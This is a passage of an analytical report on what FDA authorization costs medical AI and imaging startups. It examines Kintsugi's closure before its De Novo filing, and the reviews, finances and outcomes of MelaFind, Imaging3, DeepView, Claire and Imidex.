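| Sertkaya and colleagues | Average of $54 million, or $522 million with failures and cost of capital | A research firm and economists at the US health department | FDA and trial records, a commercial cost database and nine experts found by referral |
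| Innolitics | Median of $16.0 million raised before the first 510(k) | A consultancy that sells 510(k) services | 37 AI software companies with a clearance and published funding |

Makower and colleagues wanted to influence a debate about reforming the FDA's reviews. Their survey's sponsors included NEA, a venture firm where Makower was a partner, and ExploraMed, a company he ran. The accounting firm PricewaterhouseCoopers checked the data and calculations but not the method. Usable answers came from about 17% of the companies that the venture firms might have reached and 31% of the manufacturers' association's members. Companies with a grievance had more reason to reply, though some told the researchers they stayed out for fear of retribution from the FDA.

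*FDA Slams Study That Accuses It of Stifling Device Innovation* (FDAnews, 2010) reports that an FDA spokesman said the low response rate may have biased the survey's results, and that its comparison with Europe was unfair because companies approach the FDA earlier in development. The survey's figure of 31 months from first contact with the FDA to clearance came from only 15 companies.

Makower and colleagues attributed $24 million of the $31 million, and $75 million of the $94 million, to activities that depend on or relate to the FDA. Sertkaya and colleagues, who reviewed the survey, attributed about half of the $94 million to clinical studies and only about a fifth to obtaining the approval itself. Regulation accounts for only part of the spending on studies, because a responsible company would run some of them even if no regulator required it, to give hospitals and insurers the evidence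 they also want.

Sertkaya and colleagues reached their own much larger total, $522 million, by including the cost of failed devices. They estimated that the stage before human studies costs $20 million and that only about 14% of devices that start it reach the market. Each success therefore has to cover roughly seven attempts, or $146 million. Adding the cost of capital over the following years brings that stage to $443 million, 85% of the total. The nine experts supplied the $20 million, the five-year length of the stage and the odds of getting past it. The 95% interval for the total runs from $205 million to $3.4 billion. The model excludes diagnostic devices and anything that goes through a 510(k), so the $522 million isn't an estimate of an imaging startup's costs.

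The two studies give very different costs for the review itself. Sertkaya and colleagues put it at $1.9 million for a PMA review of 17.4 months, or about $106,000 a month. Companies in the 2010 survey reported spending more than $740,000 a month during that stage, and more than $520,000 a month during a 510(k). The figures probably differ because the model covers the cost of the application, while the companies counted everything they spent during the wait. The higher figure is closer to the truth for a startup with one product, and the lower one for a large manufacturer with other products to work on.

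Innolitics' benchmark is more useful to an imaging company, though it has limitations. The middle half of the 37 companies had raised between $7.9 million and $33.3 million before their first clearance. Among the 29 that had raised $50 million or less, the median was $11.0 million. Companies may have spent less than they raised, but the figures leave out grants, founders' savings and undisclosed rounds. Innolitics gathered the data with AI tools and warns that some errors may remain. It also compares the medians with its own offer of a clearance for $5 million in 12 months, so it benefits if the typical path looks slow and expensive.

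The sample includes only companies that got a clearance, so it doesn't show how much the others spent before they stopped. Even among these companies, a quarter took more than 41.7 months to get from their first funding round to clearance. A startup with 30 months of cash would have closed nearly a year before that. Expenses continue after clearance, and the companies raised a median of $11.6 million for each further 510(k), most of it for sales, installation and other work beyond the application.

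The consulting firm BCG, working with UCLA Biodesign, counted $14 billion of venture investment in 387 medical AI companies since 2010, an average of about $36 million each. That average includes money for sales and expansion, and a few very large funding rounds raise it.

Estimates are rougher for companies without a predicate. Innolitics cites $18 million to $55 million for De Novo or autonomous products, compared with $8 million to $20 million for a lean 510(k). The maker of IDx-DR, an autonomous eye test, had raised about $22 million before the test received its De Novo grant in 2018. The test's main trial enrolled 900 people at ten primary care sites. Kintsugi, a speech-analysis startup, spent $16 million on regulatory work alone.

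## Kintsugi, which ran out of money before authorization

Kintsugi's software analyzed voices, not images, but its case is relevant to imaging because the company took the De Novo route. A startup with a new kind of imaging software, such as a program that drafts reports, will probably have to do the same. The case is also unusually well documented, since the founder, Grace Chang, described the process to the FDA in public three months before the company closed.

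Chang founded the company in Berkeley, California, in 2019. The software checked a short sample of ordinary speech for signs of depression, using qualities such as pitch, pauses and rhythm rather than the words. A clinician would talk to a patient as usual, often by phone or video, and get a discreet signal if the patient's voice resembled those of people with moderate or severe depression. According to BiotechHunter's *Kintsugi Voice Device Pivotal Study*, a copy of the company's entry in the federal trial registry, the device was for patients aged 22 and over and would not replace the clinician's own assessment.

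Nico's *4 Years in Limbo*, an issue of the startup newsletter Failory, lists an $8 million seed round in 2021, a $20 million Series A in 2022, and no later round. Chang's closing letter, *Kintsugi's Next Chapter*, put the total at $30 million. Research grants may explain the difference, since her Milken Institute biography mentions several from the National Science Foundation.

### Four meetings in four years

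Kintsugi made one pre-submission a year from 2022 to 2025, and each led to an hour-long meeting with the FDA. Chang listed the topics in Kintsugi's *Voice Biomarker AI in Mental Health*, her slides for the November 2025 hearing.

| Year | What the meeting covered | Main study under way |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | The De Novo route and the ground truth | 14,898 voice samples compared with a questionnaire |
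| 2023 | Intended use, ground truth, pilot results and the design of the pivotal study | None registered at this scale |
| 2024 | Minimum sensitivity and specificity, the statistical plan, and how experts would settle diagnoses | Pilot with 500 people, from March |
| 2025 | Design of studies of clinical usefulness, repeatability and ease of use | Pivotal study with up to 1,000 people, from March |

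The company and the FDA discussed the ground truth in each of the first three years. In 2025, as the pivotal study (the main one meant to support the application) was starting, they were still discussing how to design three other kinds of study.

Both later studies compared the software with a clinician's interview. BiotechHunter's *Kintsugi Voice Device Pilot Study* lists March 22, 2025 as the completion date for the pilot's main data collection, and the pivotal study started five days later. ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Kintsugi Voice Device Pivotal Study* describes a study of English-speaking adults in the United States who reported some disruption to their daily lives. It excluded people who had a voice disorder, had had a stroke or brain injury, or smoked more than 20 cigarettes a day. Even good results would not have shown how the software performed in the excluded groups or in other languages,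 although Chang described it as language-agnostic.

On November 6, 2025, she spoke at a meeting of the FDA's Digital Health Advisory Committee on generative AI for mental health. The committee gives non-binding advice, and hers was one of 16 presentations in the part of the meeting open to the public. In the transcript, FDA's *Digital Health Advisory Committee Meeting* (2025), she calls the process thoughtful and rigorous but says that feedback cycles of 100 days or more are very hard on startups. Other speakers wanted stricter requirements. Diana Zuckerman of the National Center for Health Research, a nonprofit, argued that the FDA should require randomized trials for AI mental health devices.

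Kintsugi announced on February 11, 2026 that it was closing, AI Directory reported.

### Did Kintsugi ever file?

Kintsugi probably never filed its De Novo submission. In FDA's *Digital Health Advisory Committee (DHAC) Meeting Brief Summary* (2025), FDA staff wrote of an "upcoming De Novo submission", and three days after the closure, Innolitics wrote that Kintsugi never got to file. Hart (2026), in *It’s not easy to get depression-detecting AI through the FDA*, reported for The Verge that the company ran out of money while waiting for its final submission. One of Chang's slides mentions a "pivotal study in its FDA De Novo submission", which sounds as if the application already existed, but in her talk she called the study "upcoming" and then said it was being submitted.

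These accounts agree if Chang's slide meant an application that the company was still preparing. The company would then have spent the "nearly four years" that Nico describes as waiting for clearance preparing its application. None of the accounts describes a refusal, and the FDA would not yet have received an application to refuse.

Whether the pivotal study finished is less clear. In its registry entry, the company planned to complete its main data collection by October 31, 2025, but also allowed a year for recruitment, which would have run to March 2026. In February 2026, the registry still listed the study as enrolling. That may mean little, because CenterWatch's *Kintsugi Voice Device Pivotal Study* (2025) shows that the entry was last updated in April 2025.

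### The $16 million

The best-known figure about Kintsugi, that it had spent more than $16 million on the FDA process, is second-hand. Nico attributes it to Chang, along with the statement that the company needed another $1 million to $4 million to finish. Innolitics repeats the $16 million as spending "on regulatory work alone". In her testimony, Chang mentioned only multiple years and multiple millions of dollars.

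The $16 million almost certainly includes much of the payroll, so it is better read as the cost of running the company while it prepared its application than as the cost of the studies and paperwork. Spread over four years, it comes to about $330,000 a month, which is close to what a small AI company spends on everything. According to Nico, Kintsugi's AI engineers cost $400,000 to $500,000 a year each. Eight of them at $450,000 would cost $14.4 million over four years. The FDA charges a small business less than $50,000 for a De Novo request.

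### When clinicians disagree

Kintsugi needed a ground truth for depression, and no scan or blood test provides one. It chose the SCID-5, a structured interview in which a clinician works through the official criteria for psychiatric diagnoses. Chang told the committee that this standard was itself shaky because its kappa was 0.28. Kappa measures how often two people agree beyond what chance would produce:

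kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose half the people in a study are depressed, and two clinicians each diagnose depression in half of them. They would agree 50% of the time by chance. A kappa of 0.28 means they agree 64% of the time, because (0.64 − 0.50) ÷ (1 − 0.50) = 0.28. If they are equally accurate and make unrelated mistakes, each is right about 76% of the time. Software that was always right would score only about 76% against one of them, because each of the clinician's mistakes would count as a mistake by the software.

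Chang gave almost the same estimate, saying that a perfect model would reach only 75% sensitivity and specificity and that many people therefore called the task impossible. On her slide, 75% is the lower bound of a 95% confidence interval for both measures. The slides don't explicitly label this as the FDA's target, but it may have been, since the 2024 meeting was partly about a lower bound. If so, flawless software would probably have failed, because in a study of 1,000 people, half of them depressed, a score of 76% has a confidence interval from about 73% to 80%.

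A better reference would solve much of this. If three such clinicians assessed each person, their majority opinion would be right about 86% of the time, so perfect software would score about 86%. The 2024 meeting covered a process for settling diagnoses, so Kintsugi was probably planning something similar. But Chang said each interview lasted an hour and a half to two hours, so one opinion on each of 1,000 participants would take 1,500 to 2,000 hours of clinicians' time. The panel for the brain-bleed startup needed about 180 hours to give three opinions on every scan.

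Chang may also have overstated the disagreement. Her figure of 0.28 matches the result for major depression in the field trials of DSM-5, the American psychiatric manual, in which clinicians interviewed patients in their usual way. Clinicians generally agree more often when they follow the SCID-5's set questions.

### How accurate the software was

The main published test is *Evaluation of an AI-Based Voice Biomarker Tool* (Mazur, Costantino and colleagues, 2025). Three of the five researchers worked for Kintsugi and held equity in it. The team recruited adults through social media, paid them $5, and asked them to record an answer to "How was your day?" Each person also filled in the PHQ-9, a nine-item depression questionnaire, and a score of 10 or more counted as moderate to severe depression. The team trained the software on 10,442 people and tested it on 4,456 others.

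Sensitivity was 71.3% and specificity 73.5%. The 95% interval for sensitivity was 69.0% to 73.5%, so this version would have missed the 75% target, if that was the target. A questionnaire is easier to obtain than a clinician's diagnosis but is a weaker reference, as Mazur and colleagues acknowledge. Sensitivity was much lower in men (59.3%) than in women (74.0%), perhaps because women made up more than two thirds of the training data.

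Those scores leave out 920 people, about a fifth of the test group, for whom the software gave no answer and recommended further evaluation. If depressed people were as likely as others to get no answer, the software flagged about 57% of the depressed people in the test. Leaving out uncertain cases is reasonable if those people then get the questionnaire, but it makes the accuracy figures look better. Chang proposed to the committee that software could give no answer in 35% of cases.

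She argued that imperfect screening would still be a great improvement, since clinicians screen for depression in only about 4% of primary care visits. The published figures allow a rough test. Of 1,000 patients, 86 would be depressed at the national rate that Mazur and colleagues cite. With today's 4% screening rate, the questionnaire would find about three of the 86. The software, used on everyone, would find about 49, wrongly classify about 20 as not depressed, and give no answer for about 18. It would also flag about 190 people who weren't depressed, so only about one flag in five would be right.

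The argument holds as long as clinics don't use the questionnaire more often. If all 1,000 patients filled it in, it would find about 76 of the 86, with about 110 false alarms. Kintsugi's product was therefore useful mainly because it took no effort from patients or staff. The company still had to show the FDA that clinicians would act sensibly on a signal that was usually wrong.

### How much the FDA's pace explains

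Four feedback cycles of 100 days took up about 13 months of the four years. If the FDA had answered in half the time, and Kintsugi had been doing nothing else while it waited, the company would have saved about 200 days, or $2.2 million at $330,000 a month. It reportedly still needed $1 million to $4 million, so faster answers might have let it finish its plan.

But the company was also doing other work. Its schedule allowed a year for the pilot and about eight months for the pivotal study, and the agency's feedback couldn't have shortened recruitment. Even if Kintsugi had applied on November 30, 2025, the planned end of the pivotal study, an average De Novo review would have brought a decision in early August 2026 and cost another $2.7 million. The request might also have ended without a grant, as most from fiscal 2024 did.

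Chang told Hart that her team had spent a lot of time teaching the FDA about AI, which is plausible for a first product of its kind. Hart also reports that the De Novo process can force a company to lock a model it would otherwise keep improving. The FDA partly addresses this with predetermined change control plans, which let it authorize a list of future updates along with the device.

The government shutdown of October and November 2025 probably mattered less. Kintsugi didn't plan to finish its pivotal study until the end of November, by which time the FDA had reopened. The agency also held its advisory meeting during the shutdown. If the shutdown did delay the company by the full six weeks, Kintsugi would have spent a little under $500,000 in that time, a significant sum for a company short of cash but too little to explain the larger gap.

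### Why nobody funded the rest

In her letter, Chang blamed a "distressed market" along with timing and luck. But the day after Kintsugi's announcement, STAT's newsletter *Mental health funding bonanza* (Aguilar, 2026) reported new funding for several mental health companies, including Talkiatry. Talkiatry provides psychiatric care by video, so it can charge for its services without waiting for the FDA. Investors in Kintsugi would have been paying for an unfinished study, an application that might fail, and a product that insurers might not cover. Chang told the committee that payment was uncertain even after clearance.

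The offers got worse as the cash ran down. Hart reports that one investor proposed about $50,000 a week in exchange for $1 million in equity, which Chang called predatory. At that rate, raising even the lowest estimate, $1 million, would have taken 20 weeks.

Nico thinks Kintsugi should have sold earlier versions as a wellness tool and used the income to pay for the clinical work. Innolitics agrees that this might have saved the company but considers the practice a way around the rules. Kintsugi did launch a detector for AI-generated voices, which the FDA does not regulate, but too late to save the company. Chang's evidence that clinics wanted the original product is thin. She described one behavioral health practice that had used the software in research over a few hundred visits and reported that about half as many patients dropped out.

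### What the company left behind

Kintsugi released most of its technology instead of selling on poor terms, a decision that displeased its investors. The released model is a network built on OpenAI's Whisper speech recognizer and trained on about 863 hours of speech from some 35,000 people, according to AlphaNeural's *Depression–Anxiety Model (DAM)*, a copy of the model's documentation. Kintsugi's former machine-learning team published a paper on the model in May, *Voice Biomarkers for Depression and Anxiety* (2026). Anyone can use the model, its scores and the matching questionnaire results, but the recordings remain private.

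A successor would still have substantial work to do before filing an application. Nicholas Cummins, who studies speech analysis at King's College London, told Hart that open releases often lack the detailed record of training, validation and safety testing that regulators expect. Kintsugi also trained the released model on questionnaire scores, so a successor would have to test it against clinicians' diagnoses.

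## Imaging companies that waited, and which survived

Kintsugi probably never reached the FDA's review stage. Four imaging device companies did, and because they were publicly traded, they had to disclose their finances while they waited. Three developed software that looks for or assesses disease, and eventually got it authorized. The fourth, Imaging3, built a scanner with no AI. It went bankrupt after the FDA refused the scanner three times, so it looks like a clear case of regulation closing a company.

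| | MelaFind | Dominion scanner | DeepView | Claire |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company | MELA Sciences | Imaging3 | Spectral AI | Perimeter Medical Imaging AI |
| Purpose | Judges whether a mole could be melanoma | Makes 3D images in real time | Marks burned skin that is unlikely to heal | Marks possible cancer at the edge of removed breast tissue |
| Route | PMA | 510(k), three times | De Novo | PMA |
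| Filed | June 2009 | June 2007, September 2009, July 2010 | June 26, 2025 | March 13, 2025 |
| Decision | Approved November 1, 2011 | Refused July 2008, January 2010, October 2010 | Granted May 21, 2026 | Approved March 3, 2026 |
| Evidence | Trial with 1,383 patients | Images the FDA found unusable | Tests of burn assessment with and without the software | Trial with 615 patients |
| Money | Investors | Investors and a loss-making equipment business | Federal contract, loans and share sales | Investors and sales of an older device |
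| Outcome | Few sales, support ended in 2017 | Bankruptcy in 2012 | In business, no significant sales expected in 2026 | In business, first two systems placed by May 2026 |

### MelaFind's 28 months

MelaFind was a hand-held camera that photographed a mole in ten bands of light, from blue to near infrared. Its software classified the mole as positive or negative based on how disorganized the mole's structure looked. The device was meant for dermatologists who weren't sure whether to biopsy a mole with some signs of melanoma.

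MELA Sciences seemed well placed when it filed its PMA for MelaFind in June 2009. The FDA had granted the device expedited review in 2006 and had signed a binding agreement on the main trial's design, including the required accuracy. The agency still found it "not approvable" at first, according to The Gray Sheet's *Mela Sciences Cites Binding Study Protocol Pact As Key To FDA Reversal*. In November 2010 an advisory panel narrowly backed MelaFind, voting 10 to 6 that it was safe, 8 to 6 that it was effective, and 8 to 7 that its benefits outweighed its risks, according to FDAnews' *Despite FDA Concerns, Panel Backs Mela Sciences’ Device* (2010).

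Six months later, MELA Sciences still had no decision and no meeting date. It petitioned the FDA's commissioner to enforce the agreement and said its investors had put more than $100 million into the technology (MELA Sciences, 2011). The FDA granted approval on November 1, 2011, more than 28 months after the filing.

Joseph Gulfo, the chief executive, credited the binding agreement for the reversal. It may have helped, but the FDA's *Summary of Safety and Effectiveness Data* (2011) emphasizes changes the company made after the panel meeting. MELA Sciences limited the device to dermatologists who had completed a training program, and under the new label, they were not to rely on a negative result alone. The company proposed the limit to dermatologists in February 2011 and the training program in May, so at least part of the delay was spent settling who should use the device.

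### Why the panel was divided

The MelaFind trial ran from January 2007 to July 2008 at seven American sites and covered 1,831 lesions. Pathologists examined every lesion under a microscope. Of the 1,632 lesions in the analysis, 175 were melanomas or other high-grade growths, and MelaFind flagged 172 of them, a sensitivity of 98.3%. It also flagged 1,300 of the other 1,457, so its specificity was only 10.8%.

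For every 1,000 lesions like these, MelaFind would classify about 902 as positive and 98 as negative. A dermatologist who relied entirely on the device could therefore skip about one biopsy in ten, but about two of the 98 skipped lesions would be melanomas or high-grade growths.

The agreement required MelaFind to have a higher specificity than the trial's dermatologists, whose specificity was 5.6%, and it did. But the comparison favored the device because the trial included only lesions that dermatologists had already chosen to remove, so it excluded the moles they had correctly left alone.

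MelaFind barely met its target for sensitivity. The company had to show with 95% confidence that the device would catch at least 95% of melanomas. It caught 112 of the 114 in this analysis, for a lower confidence limit of 95.1%. With one more miss, the trial would have failed. The analysis left out 162 lesions, 27 of them melanomas, mostly because the device gave no usable reading. Lesions that MelaFind couldn't read were more likely to be dangerous (18.7%) than those it flagged as positive (11.7%). If each unreadable dangerous lesion counts as a miss, the device found 173 of 205 dangerous lesions, or 84%.

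The best evidence in MelaFind's favor came from an online study in which 110 dermatologists looked at photographs of 130 lesions from the trial. On average, they would have left 28% of the melanomas in place, compared with 3% for MelaFind. But they would also have avoided biopsies on 51% of the other lesions, compared with 9% for MelaFind. The four dermatologists who caught at least 95% of the melanomas would have avoided biopsies on about 10% of the other lesions. MelaFind performed much like a dermatologist who removes nearly everything. That could still be useful, since missing a melanoma is far worse than removing a harmless mole, but a cautious doctor can get similar results without the device.

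### Few dermatologists bought it

MELA Sciences installed its first commercial system in March 2012. No insurer was paying for the scan, so the company planned for dermatologists to charge patients directly (MELA Sciences, 2012). Its *Form 10-K* for 2014 reports revenue of $0.3 million in 2012 and $0.5 million in 2013, below what the company had expected. By the end of March 2014, it had accumulated losses of $176.1 million. Revenue rose to $0.9 million in 2014, but the company's results for that year put the cost of revenue at $4.9 million.

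The company then had to wait for insurance coverage. A medical panel accepted billing codes for the scan in early 2015, to take effect in January 2016, more than four years after the FDA's approval. The codes only let the company start asking insurers to pay, and MELA Sciences (2015) expected minimal sales until insurers agreed to pay.

In June 2015 the maker of MelaFind bought a psoriasis laser business for $42.5 million, and it later renamed itself Strata Skin Sciences. According to its *Form 10-K* for 2016, too few dermatologists had accepted MelaFind to justify spending more on it. In March 2017 the company told the 90 American owners that it would stop supporting the device on September 30.

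The delay hurt MELA Sciences, which had to pay its staff for more than two years with no MelaFind revenue. But a faster review would probably not have saved the product. If the FDA had decided within 320 days, its current goal for a PMA that goes to a panel, the company could have started selling about a year and a half earlier. MelaFind's first year and a half of sales brought in well under $1 million. An earlier start would have left more money for the long effort to win insurance coverage, but the device would still have flagged nine lesions in ten.

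### Imaging3 had nothing under review when it failed

Imaging3, of Burbank, California, sold and repaired refurbished imaging equipment at a loss. It hoped to profit from the Dominion scanner, an O-shaped machine that AuntMinnie's *Imaging3 files for bankruptcy* describes as a cross between a CT scanner and a mobile X-ray arm. Surgeons might have used its live 3D images during operations.

Investors expected the FDA to clear it quickly. According to the Los Angeles Business Journal, the shares rose 6,000% over about three months in 2009, and the 13-employee company's market value exceeded $700 million in November. Its founder, Dean Janes, had said in paid television appearances that he expected authorization by the end of that month.

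The FDA refused the scanner for the second time in January 2010 and for the third time that October. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) sued Imaging3 and Janes for fraud, and its *Complaint* (2013) describes the October letter in detail. To show that its scanner matched the predicates, Imaging3 had compared its images with samples from the predicate makers' websites, a method the FDA called "scientifically invalid and useless." The reviewers couldn't tell whether the poor images came from the machine, how the company had taken them, or the display settings. They also thought that vibration might blur the images and that the scanner might overheat under surgical drapes. The software documents had too little detail for them to evaluate.

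The SEC alleged that Janes told investors ten days later that the objections were mostly administrative and had nothing to do with safety or image quality.

Imaging3 filed for bankruptcy protection on September 13, 2012. Clinica's *Two years after FDA rejection, Imaging3 seeks Chapter 11 protection* linked the filing to the FDA. The refusals clearly mattered, since the company's plan depended on the scanner. The speed of the reviews probably mattered very little, because faster reviews would only have led to earlier refusals. The FDA had an application from Imaging3 for about 20 of the 63 months between the first application and the bankruptcy. For the last 23 months it had nothing to review, because the company never sent the new application it had promised.

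Imaging3 had other problems too. It lost $17.9 million in 2011 on revenue of $1.1 million, and a group of dissident shareholders was suing. A judge confirmed its reorganization plan in July 2013, Janes stayed on as chief executive, and the company announced that it would apply to the FDA again. Almost six years later, the company was still planning to file a 510(k), according to its *GBI Commences Extraction in Their State-of-the-Art Facilities* (2019).

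The other company in that announcement, Grapefruit Boulevard Investments, was a cannabis business. In May 2019 it completed a reverse acquisition of Imaging3, a deal in which a private company takes over a listed one and gets its place on the stock market. At the same time, it announced $10 million of debt and equity financing to expand (Grapefruit Boulevard Investments, 2019).

### DeepView and the federal contract

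Spectral AI's DeepView takes images of a burn, and its software highlights areas that are unlikely to heal within 21 days with conservative treatment alone. A surgeon can use this along with an examination to help choose a treatment, but the software isn't precise enough to show where to cut.

The FDA granted the company's De Novo request on May 21, 2026, 329 days after the request date of June 26, 2025 given in the grant letter (FDA, 2026). The letter also gives March 6, 2026, only 76 days before the decision, as the day the agency received the request, and doesn't explain the gap. Before the end of 2025, the company was already describing the request as submitted, and the file number, DEN250028, appears to be from that year. March 6 may therefore be the day the FDA received a complete reply to its questions. The 329-day wait is a little shorter than the median of 372 days for AI devices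 that got a De Novo grant in 2024.

The grant created a new class II category for software that helps clinicians assess skin wounds. Companies that enter the category later will have to show that clinicians characterize wounds more accurately with their software than without it.

Spectral AI could afford the wait largely because of a contract with the Biomedical Advanced Research and Development Authority (BARDA), a federal agency that funds medical products the country might need in an emergency. The contract is worth up to $150 million, of which BARDA had committed $54.9 million by March 2026. Spectral AI (2026) reported revenue of $19.7 million for 2025, mainly from this contract. After direct costs, $8.9 million was left, about half of what the company spent on administration and other overhead.

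The contract alone wasn't enough to keep Spectral AI running. The company began 2025 with $5.2 million in cash and used $9.9 million in its operations that year. Without new money, it would have run out in early July, less than two weeks after the date on its De Novo request. It raised about $20 million during the year through loans, sales of new shares and investors exercising their rights to buy stock, and ended the year with $15.4 million.

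BARDA also paid for development work, not for the FDA review, so Spectral AI's income fell as the studies finished. Its revenue in the last quarter of 2025, when the FDA had the request, was $3.8 million, half the figure from a year earlier. A startup that relies on a development contract can expect a similar drop as its review begins. Spectral AI has partly solved this by getting another $31.7 million from BARDA to develop new features, which gives its engineers paid work after the burn product is finished.

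Whether hospitals will buy DeepView is still unclear. In March 2026, before the grant, the company forecast $18.5 million in revenue for the year and expected little of it to come from burn-product sales.

### Claire and the last $421,000

When a surgeon removes a breast tumor and leaves the rest of the breast, a pathologist later checks the edges of the removed tissue for cancer. If there is any, the patient may need a second operation. Perimeter's Claire scans the tissue with near-infrared light during the first operation, and its AI marks suspicious spots so the surgeon can remove more right away.

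According to FDA's *Summary of Safety and Effectiveness Data* (2026), the device got Breakthrough status on April 14, 2021. The approval came almost five years later:

| Stage | Days |
|---|---|
| Breakthrough status to first patient in the trial | 231 |
| First patient to end of data collection | 1,055 |
| End of data collection to PMA filing | 143 |
| PMA filing to approval | 355 |
| Total | 1,784 |

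The FDA's review took a fifth of that time, and the trial took three fifths. MelaFind also took about five years to go from expedited status to approval, but the FDA's review took almost half of that time.

Perimeter chose a trial design that required many patients. Of the 615 who enrolled, 133 were in a training phase for surgeons, and the company tested an early version of the algorithm on another 165. As it had planned from the start, it then updated the software and tested it on the other 317, so the FDA judged the version Perimeter wanted to sell. But at the trial's average pace, enrolling the 165 patients took about nine months.

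In the main analysis of 206 patients, 35 still had cancer at an edge after surgeons finished the operation in the usual way. That number fell to 28 after the surgeons used Claire and removed more tissue where they thought it necessary. The benefit was seven patients, or 3.4%, against a target of more than 1%. Claire also led surgeons to remove extra tissue with no cancer at its edge from 67 patients, though the amounts were small. With the device's help, surgeons identified only 16 of the 65 cancerous edges that remained. The investigators attributed no complications to the device.

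Breakthrough status doesn't seem to have made the review especially fast. FDA's *Premarket Approval (PMA)* database (2026) records that the device did not get expedited review, and its 355-day review was longer than the 320-day average for PMAs filed in fiscal 2024. The FDA authorized a PCCP along with the device.

The approval came just in time. Perimeter Medical Imaging AI (2026) reported about $421,000 in cash on March 31, four weeks after the decision. Its operations had used $2.2 million over the previous three months, so the cash would last about 17 days. It had already cut operating expenses by 30% from a year earlier, and an older imaging device without the new AI was bringing in about $385,000 a quarter. In April the chief executive, Adrian Mendes, lent the company about $2 million through debentures he can convert into shares. In May it raised another $5.5 million by selling stock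 and warrants. The new money would last about ten months at the same spending rate.

Of the four companies, Perimeter could most easily have closed because of a slower review. Each additional month would have cost it about $730,000, more than it had left. Investors might still have rescued it without an approval, but probably in exchange for a larger share of the company. The trial's length was at least as important, because Perimeter had to pay for 1,055 days of enrollment and data collection before the review began.

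Perimeter's position is still fragile. In May it announced the first two placements of Claire, both at hospitals replacing Perimeter's older device. It also counted nearly 50 potential customers, a little over a dozen of whom had gone beyond initial interest.

### Closures that nobody reports

Neither Kintsugi nor any of these four was an imaging AI startup that closed with an application pending. Some startups may well have closed that way without leaving enough evidence for an outsider to tell why.

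The FDA counts the applications that it refuses or that companies withdraw, but it doesn't name the companies. Even Imaging3's refusal letter became public only because an investor requested it under the Freedom of Information Act and posted it online in January 2011. The company didn't publish the letter until February 2013. The Gray Sheet could report that Guided Therapeutics, which makes the cervical cancer scanner LuViva, had received a "not approvable" letter because the company talked about it. Guided Therapeutics thought the letter fitted a trend for devices that use light to detect cancer.

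A private startup doesn't have to say publicly why it closed. Its founders may want to raise money again, and its investors gain little from publicity about a loss. Some startups sell their software or team to a larger company before the cash runs out, and the announcement may not mention the shortage. Others change products. A list of dissolved companies would omit both MELA Sciences, which went on to sell lasers, and Imaging3, which ended up owned by a cannabis business, because both continued as legal entities.

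Spectral AI and Perimeter are also publicly traded, so they probably make the wait look easier to survive than it is for most startups. Perimeter could sell shares to the public within weeks of nearly running out of money, while a private startup with 17 days of cash would depend on a few existing investors.

Researchers could get a better count by searching trial registries for imaging studies whose sponsors no longer exist, then requesting the FDA's letters to those companies. The letters would show whether the FDA had refused the product, was waiting for an answer, or had never received an application.

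## Companies that failed after authorization

MELA Sciences received FDA approval but sold very little. If most failed companies end that way, faster FDA review would save few of them. Imidex, a Denver startup, is a useful case because its product and regulatory route were ordinary. It made detection software for chest X-rays and received 510(k) clearance.

### What Imidex could prove

Imidex's VisiRad XR marks possible lung nodules and masses between 6 and 60 mm across. 510k Database (2026), an independent site that republishes FDA records, shows that the agency received the application on October 3, 2022 and cleared it 304 days later, on August 3, 2023. That is slow for a radiology 510(k), since four in five of those filed in fiscal 2024 took 219 days or less. The clearance letter also lists July 3, 2023 as a date of receipt, probably because Imidex finished answering the FDA's questions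 that day, a month before the decision.

The FDA's published summary describes two studies. The standalone test used scans from a national trial of current and former heavy smokers and from emergency departments in Montana and Colorado. The software's sensitivity was 83%, with an average of 1.5 false marks per image, and its AUC was a modest 0.73.

In the reader study, 24 radiologists at two sites read a total of 600 X-rays, first alone and then with the software. Their average AUC rose by 0.027, a small but statistically significant gain. Sensitivity rose by 7.6 percentage points and specificity fell by 8.6.

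Whether a hospital would want that trade depends on how many of its X-rays show a nodule. Suppose it takes 50,000 chest X-rays a year and 2% show one. If its radiologists changed as much as those in the study, they would catch about 76 more patients with nodules and wrongly flag about 4,200 more patients without them. MassDevice reported a much higher estimate from Imidex of 750 more nodules or masses found a year at the same volume. With the reader study's gain in sensitivity, about one X-ray in five would have to show a nodule to reach that number. Imidex cited its standalone test for the figure, so it may have assumed that radiologists miss far more in ordinary work than they did in the study.

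The software also couldn't save radiologists reading time, because its clearance allows them to use it only after their own first reading. At 1.5 false marks per image, the hospital's radiologists would see about 75,000 false marks a year, and dismissing them at five seconds each would take more than 100 hours.

### Why Imidex sold

On November 29, 2024, almost 16 months after the clearance, Imidex (2024) announced that it planned to sell the company at the annual meeting of the Radiological Society of North America in Chicago. Chief executive Wes Bolsen said he wanted the algorithm to go to a company that could deploy it faster. The buyer would get the clearance, patents issued that summer, and a large set of chest X-rays labeled for nodules and seven other findings, such as fractures and collapsed lungs. Imidex advertised the 83% sensitivity but didn't mention the false marks. It also called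 the product a "patient acquisition tool", presumably because hospitals earn money from the follow-up scans and treatment.

In 2025 Imidex sold the algorithm, the patents and the data. MedTech Spectrum's *Imidex's FDA-Cleared Lung Cancer Detection Algorithm Acquired* reports that Imidex disclosed neither the buyer nor the price. Keith Hearon, the chairman, said the board had hired Bolsen less than a year earlier to lead commercialization. He hoped the sale would make the product commercially available sooner and bring it into clinical practice, which suggests that it had few users. Neither announcement names a customer or gives a sales figure.

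Imidex did not blame the FDA in these announcements, though a company selling a cleared product has little reason to complain about the regulator. A review of 146 days, the median for radiology AI devices in 2024, would have given Imidex about five more months to find customers. It had already had 16 months, so the extra time would probably not have changed the result.

### Who pays when a hospital uses AI

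FDA authorization lets a company sell its software but doesn't oblige anyone to pay for it. Healthcare providers usually bill insurers using codes from the American Medical Association's Current Procedural Terminology (CPT). Category III codes are temporary and let insurers track new services, while Category I codes are permanent and are for established services. Insurers can refuse to pay for a service with either type of code.

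Few imaging AI products have a permanent billing code. Radiology Business' *Radiology AI vendors shift focus to workflow integration and enterprise value* names two uses that do, both for heart CT. One estimates how much a narrowed artery restricts blood flow (fractional flow reserve, or FFR-CT), and the other measures plaque in the artery walls. Radiology Business' *How will Medicare pay for imaging AI?* reported that Medicare, the federal insurance program mainly for people 65 and older, had assigned payment for only about 10 of the nearly 900 AI products the FDA had authorized by then.

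Medicare usually makes a single payment for each hospital admission, based on the diagnosis and how ill the patient is, as the American College of Radiology's *FY2027 IPPS Final Rule Detailed Summary* explains. If the hospital buys software to find strokes faster, the payment stays the same and the hospital covers the cost from its budget.

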